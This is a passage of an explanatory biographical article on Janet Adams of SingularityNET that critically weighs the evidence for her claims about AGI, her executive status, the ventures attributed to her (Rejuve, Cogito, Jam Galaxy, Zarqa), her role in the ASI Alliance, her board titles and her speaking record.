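Adams had also told Waters that no single company building AI by traditional means could keep up with the pace of progress, and that tens of thousands of developers working together on a blockchain would do better. Yet the model that prompted the claims of AGI came from OpenAI, which she had named among the big players that should not control the technology. Her prediction of when AGI would arrive therefore held up better than her prediction of who would build it. This makes her worry about concentrated ownership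 more pressing, but gives less reason to expect that SingularityNET will prevent it.

She made a more practical argument in a talk at the Global AI Show, which TeamDay, a site that summarises AI talks, dates to 2026. She said that industries where mistakes are unacceptable, such as finance, healthcare and aviation, could not use large language models for serious work and needed neural-symbolic systems whose reasoning regulators could approve. Even a model that reasons very well may be unable to explain accurately why it refused someone a loan, so this part of her argument does not depend on neural networks being bad at reasoning.

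Her evidence for it was weaker. She cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found no measurable return from 95% of generative AI pilots, and recalled AI teams that had opened enthusiastically and then shut down. But in 2019 she had called the AI "the easy bit" of a project. If she was right, most of those pilots could have failed because of problems that a neural-symbolic model would not fix.

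### Whether she is still chief operating officer

TeamDay lists Adams as SingularityNET's current chief operating officer. However, a copy of SingularityNET's team page saved in March 2026 lists no chief operating officer and names only Goertzel and the chief financial officer, Mario Casiraghi, as the executive team.

The page is weak evidence that she had left. Its text is undated, and it also omits Taylor, even though the organisation had announced his or her appointment as chief marketing officer the previous July. SingularityNET may have chosen to show fewer executives. There is no known notice of Adams's departure or of a successor. She was very probably still in the post in late 2025, when she spoke to Waters, and may well have stayed in 2026, but her position at the end of that year is unconfirmed.

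## Her ventures, advisory roles and public recognition

Part of Adams's job at SingularityNET was to help launch companies that would apply its technology to particular industries. Future Blockchain Summit calls her a co-founder of four: Rejuve Biotech, Cogito Protocol, Jam Galaxy and Zarqa. "Co-founder" has no fixed legal meaning and can describe someone who had the idea and owns half the shares, or an executive of the parent organisation who helped with the launch.

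Several conference sites repeat parts of the claim, but they probably all got it from Adams, since organisers often print the biography a speaker sends them. Eventible has a version in the first person ("My leadership role at SingularityNET"). WebX, a blockchain conference in Tokyo, and IFA Berlin, a consumer electronics fair, use many of the same sentences with "Janet" in place of "I". These pages therefore count as one source. Each venture's own publications about its management are better evidence.

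### Rejuve Biotech

Rejuve Biotech, also called Rejuve.Bio, studies long-lived fruit flies to find treatments for ageing. Researchers selectively bred these "Methuselah" flies over hundreds of generations, and they live up to five times as long as wild ones, according to Live Forever Club's *Rejuve Biotech*. The company's AI searches a knowledge graph that combines human databases with data on flies and other laboratory organisms. For instance, if the long-lived flies shared an unusual version of a stress-resistance gene, the software could look for a related human gene and for compounds that affect it. Each lead would then need laboratory tests and clinical trials, because a gene that helps a fly may do little for a person.

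Kennedy Schaal, a biologist who worked on the flies at the University of California, Irvine, runs the company. Africa Tech Summit's *Kennedy Schaal* calls her its founder and chief executive, and *Rejuve Bio*, an entry on the longevity site Lifespan.io, also lists her as chief executive. No known company page lists a role for Adams. She may have helped set up the business inside SingularityNET, but there is no sign that she managed it.

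According to Live Forever Club's undated summary, *Rejuve.Bio combines AI with fruit fly genetics*, the company expected its platform to produce promising leads within 6 to 12 months. It has produced no known treatment so far. Schaal's profile, which was online in March 2026, described the company as still developing its AI systems, so it was probably active then but still doing research.

### Cogito Protocol

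Most stablecoins, digital coins meant to hold a steady price, track the dollar. Cogito Protocol proposed "tracercoins" that would track measures of human progress instead. GCOIN would follow an index of progress towards a net-zero economy. XCOIN would follow technological progress, and its price would swing more. At first, a full reserve of other assets would back the coins. Later, the reserve would cover only part of their value, and software would adjust the reserve and the supply of coins to keep prices near the indices.

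Blockchain Wire's *Cogito Announces New Digital Asset Class* (2023) forecast that the green index would rise by roughly 1–2%, presumably per year. If people held a million GCOINs worth $1 each and Cogito had $1 million in reserve, a 2% rise would make the coins worth $1.02 million, so the reserve would have to earn $20,000. The issuer of a dollar coin can hold dollars, but nobody can buy progress towards net zero, so Cogito would have to earn the money from some unrelated investment. If the reserve covered only 80% of the coins' value, it would run out before the last fifth of holders could cash in, which anyone who had worked in bank risk would recognise as a bank run.

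Adams discussed risk management in public with Cogito's chief executive, Cloris Chen, in the spring of 2023. SingularityNET (2023) described her on its Telegram channel as its own chief operating officer. For a question session on 25 May, it listed Goertzel, Adams "and the Cogito Protocol team". She seems to have supported Cogito from the parent organisation, which suggests that Chen ran it, though Adams may still have been a co-founder.

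Cogito scheduled the launch of its governance token, CGV, for 2 June 2023. SingularityNET advertised a demonstration of the first tracercoin, but there is no known public release of GCOIN or XCOIN. According to CoinMarketCap's *Cogito Protocol*, the project later became Cogito Finance and turned to the more conventional business of issuing digital tokens that represent bonds and shares. Chen was still chief executive in May 2024, according to a company newsletter (Cogito, 2024).

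That October, Cogito announced a merger with two other blockchain projects, SingularityDAO and SelfKey. The new business, Singularity Finance, would issue tokens representing assets such as AI chips, CoinDesk (2024) reported. Each CGV would become 10.89 new tokens. The ratio was based on the tokens' average prices over 200 days, so the conversion would not make holdings ten times more valuable. SingularityDAO's token holders approved the plan, according to The Defiant's *SingularityDAO Approves Merger With Cogito Finance and SelfKey Following SDAO Community Vote*.

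Chainwire's press release *SingularityDAO, Cogito Finance, and SelfKey Merge To Build the Foundation* (2024) names Goertzel, Chen and SingularityNET's chief financial officer, Mario Casiraghi, but not Adams, as future leaders of the merged business. It is unconfirmed whether Singularity Finance was active in 2026, but Cogito's original idea appears to have ended well before then.

### Jam Galaxy

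Jam Galaxy is both a technology project and a band, whose lead singer is a humanoid robot called Desdemona. Adams's biographies say that she "was with the team" that launched Jam Galaxy in June 2022 at the NAMM music trade show in Los Angeles. Only Future Blockchain Summit goes further and credits her with co-founding the technology project.

The project lets musicians in different places play together over a network with very short delays. The designer Nenad Milosevic reports in *SingularityNET* having worked on it in 2024 with Deep Noise Labs, a part of SingularityNET. By June 2026 its home page, Jam Galaxy's *Accelerating Data to Sync the World*, offered a music service and access to the underlying network for other businesses, so the project was probably active that year, though the number of users is unknown.

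The service cannot quite deliver the music "from anywhere in perfect sync" advertised on its home page, because signals take time to travel. They move through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so even a perfectly straight cable from London to New York would add about 28 milliseconds each way, which is around the delay where musicians usually start to have trouble keeping time together. A good network can remove most of the other delays, so the service should work best for people in the same region.

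No known Jam Galaxy page names Adams as a founder or manager. CoinDesk's conference biography *Dr Ben Goertzel* (2024) lists Goertzel as chief scientist of Rejuve, Cogito and Jam Galaxy, but he or his staff may have written it, a weakness it shares with Adams's biography.

### Zarqa

Adams's role is much clearer at Zarqa, which set out to build language models for the Middle East with the neural-symbolic approach that she favours. SingularityNET held a public question session about Zarqa on 24 April 2023 and named Adams as co-chief executive alongside Sergey Shalyapin, SingularityNET's chief technology officer. Alexey Potapov, who led the OpenCog Hyperon project, was Zarqa's chief AI officer. All three still had their jobs at SingularityNET, so at that point Zarqa was more like a new division than an independent start-up. Although SingularityNET was describing its own venture, it gave a specific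 job and date, which is better evidence of Adams's role than the "co-founder" label.

It is less clear what Zarqa delivered, as there is no known public release of a Zarqa model. In a May 2024 announcement issued from Sydney, Elohim Technology (2024) said it had formed a partnership with SingularityNET and Zarqa. Adams also promoted the work in the Gulf, where Arab News' *Concierge robots set to become reality in the hospitality sector* quoted her on combining large language models with other AI methods.

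TeamDay listed her as Zarqa's current co-chief executive in mid-2026 and placed the company in the United Arab Emirates. But the profile summarizes her talks and may repeat an old title, so it is uncertain whether Zarqa was still operating.

### The ASI Alliance

In her interview with TechRound, Adams called herself a co-founder of the ASI Alliance. Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed it in March 2024, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. The three projects finished merging their tokens in June, which is probably why some accounts give June as the founding date. Cudos, which supplies computing power, joined later that year.

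The ASI Alliance's 2024 document *Leadership and Governance* names Goertzel as chief executive and Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman. Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy were to represent Ocean. Adams is the only other person it profiles, and it gives her title at SingularityNET but no post in the Alliance. It does not name individual founders. Because she was a senior executive at one of the three founding organisations and is profiled in the document, it is reasonable for her to say that she helped to form the Alliance. "Co-founder" is a looser description, and the Alliance's own pages do not use it for her.

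She told TechRound that the Alliance proved that people go further together. Ocean left on 9 October 2025 and withdrew the directors it had appointed. Ocean said that Fetch.ai had pressed it to convert tokens held by a separate treasury, and that the Alliance's management was slow and cared more about show than about products. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026) reports that Fetch.ai and SingularityNET disputed this.

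The Alliance's board replied that Ocean appeared to have broken its contracts and had harmed the token's price. The board suspended the software that converted tokens between the projects and took legal advice on compensation, according to ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD* (2025). When Adams described the Alliance to Waters in late 2025, she mentioned Fetch.ai and Cudos but not Ocean. Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)* lists the members in 2026 as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Cudos.

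Adams also told Waters that more than 2 million AI agents were running on the Alliance's platform. Hayes describes an audit by Robin Dey and Panyanon Viradecha in early 2026 that found just over 36,000 active on the underlying protocol, less than 2% of her figure. The larger numbers that Fetch.ai advertised seem to include agents that were only registered on its marketplace. If Adams counted the same way, her figure may have been an accurate total of registrations but a poor measure of use. Hayes does report real activity on the network, with over 34 million transactions in 2025.

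Adams had expected the main network of ASI:Chain, her own project, to open in the first half of 2026, but it did not. Hayes found the blockchain still at the developer stage at the end of July. In November the Alliance released a new version of the chain's digital wallet, which could move tokens between test networks, according to CoinMarketCap's *Latest Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET) News Update* (2026).

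### Board and advisory posts

The best evidence of a board seat is the ASI Alliance's *Team* page, which in April 2026 listed Adams as "Board Director in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Council". The page gives no starting date, so it doesn't show whether she was on the board during the dispute with Ocean.

The title is also ambiguous. A company director has legal duties to the company and can be personally liable for breaking them, whereas a council member may only give advice. The Alliance does have a legal company, Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, but the board's statement about Ocean does not name the directors. Companies House, the British register, has no known entry for Adams as a director, but she could still be one legally because the company may be registered in another country. It is safest to say that the Alliance calls her a board director and that no company register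 has yet confirmed it.

Adams founded Women in AI, an informal group of women executives, in 2019, according to her SingularityNET biographies. The group aimed to assess the harm AI might do to women's jobs, particularly in developing countries, and to help reduce it, according to Mondo.NYC. The biographies list no separate advisory posts.

The group fits her earlier work for the Compass network, but Mondo.NYC names no other members and mentions no meetings or findings. The group has no known publications. A larger non-profit is also called Women in AI, so work published under that name should not be credited to Adams's group without further evidence.

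### Conferences, profiles and awards

Adams's public recognition has mostly been invitations to speak. At WebX on 26 July 2023, she had a 15-minute slot to talk about giving a robot a personality. SingularityNET launched Yaya Labs, a creative studio that works on robotics, at the same event, according to The Cryptonomist. In October she was on a panel about AGI and musicians at Mondo.NYC, where one of the two other speakers also worked for SingularityNET (Mondo.NYC, *Making Sure the AGI Revolution is Beneficial for Musicians and Their Fans*, 2023). IFA Berlin and Future Blockchain Summit also listed her as a speaker, though their pages do not give dates for her appearances.

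She later spoke at a hospitality summit in Riyadh, where she was also listed for a fireside chat with Desdemona. The event page advertises the April 2025 summit but lists her sessions on Tuesday 30 April, a date that fits 2024. These invitations show that organisers in several industries thought she would interest their audiences. They also let SingularityNET promote its work, so they are weak evidence of what experts thought of her own work.

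TechRound named Adams its "Founder of the Week", although she said in the interview that she had not started SingularityNET. The feature is a written Q&A, and TechRound invites other founders to ask about taking part, so it is more publicity than a prize. Cointelegraph Magazine's October 2025 profile of her shows that she had become a recognised spokesperson in the cryptocurrency press, where SingularityNET was already well known.

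Adams has no known juried award or place in a ranked list. "Top Rated Speakers" is the name of Eventible's speaker directory, not an award or ranking. Speakers usually put awards in their biographies, and Adams mentions none in hers, so she had probably not won a major one when she wrote them.
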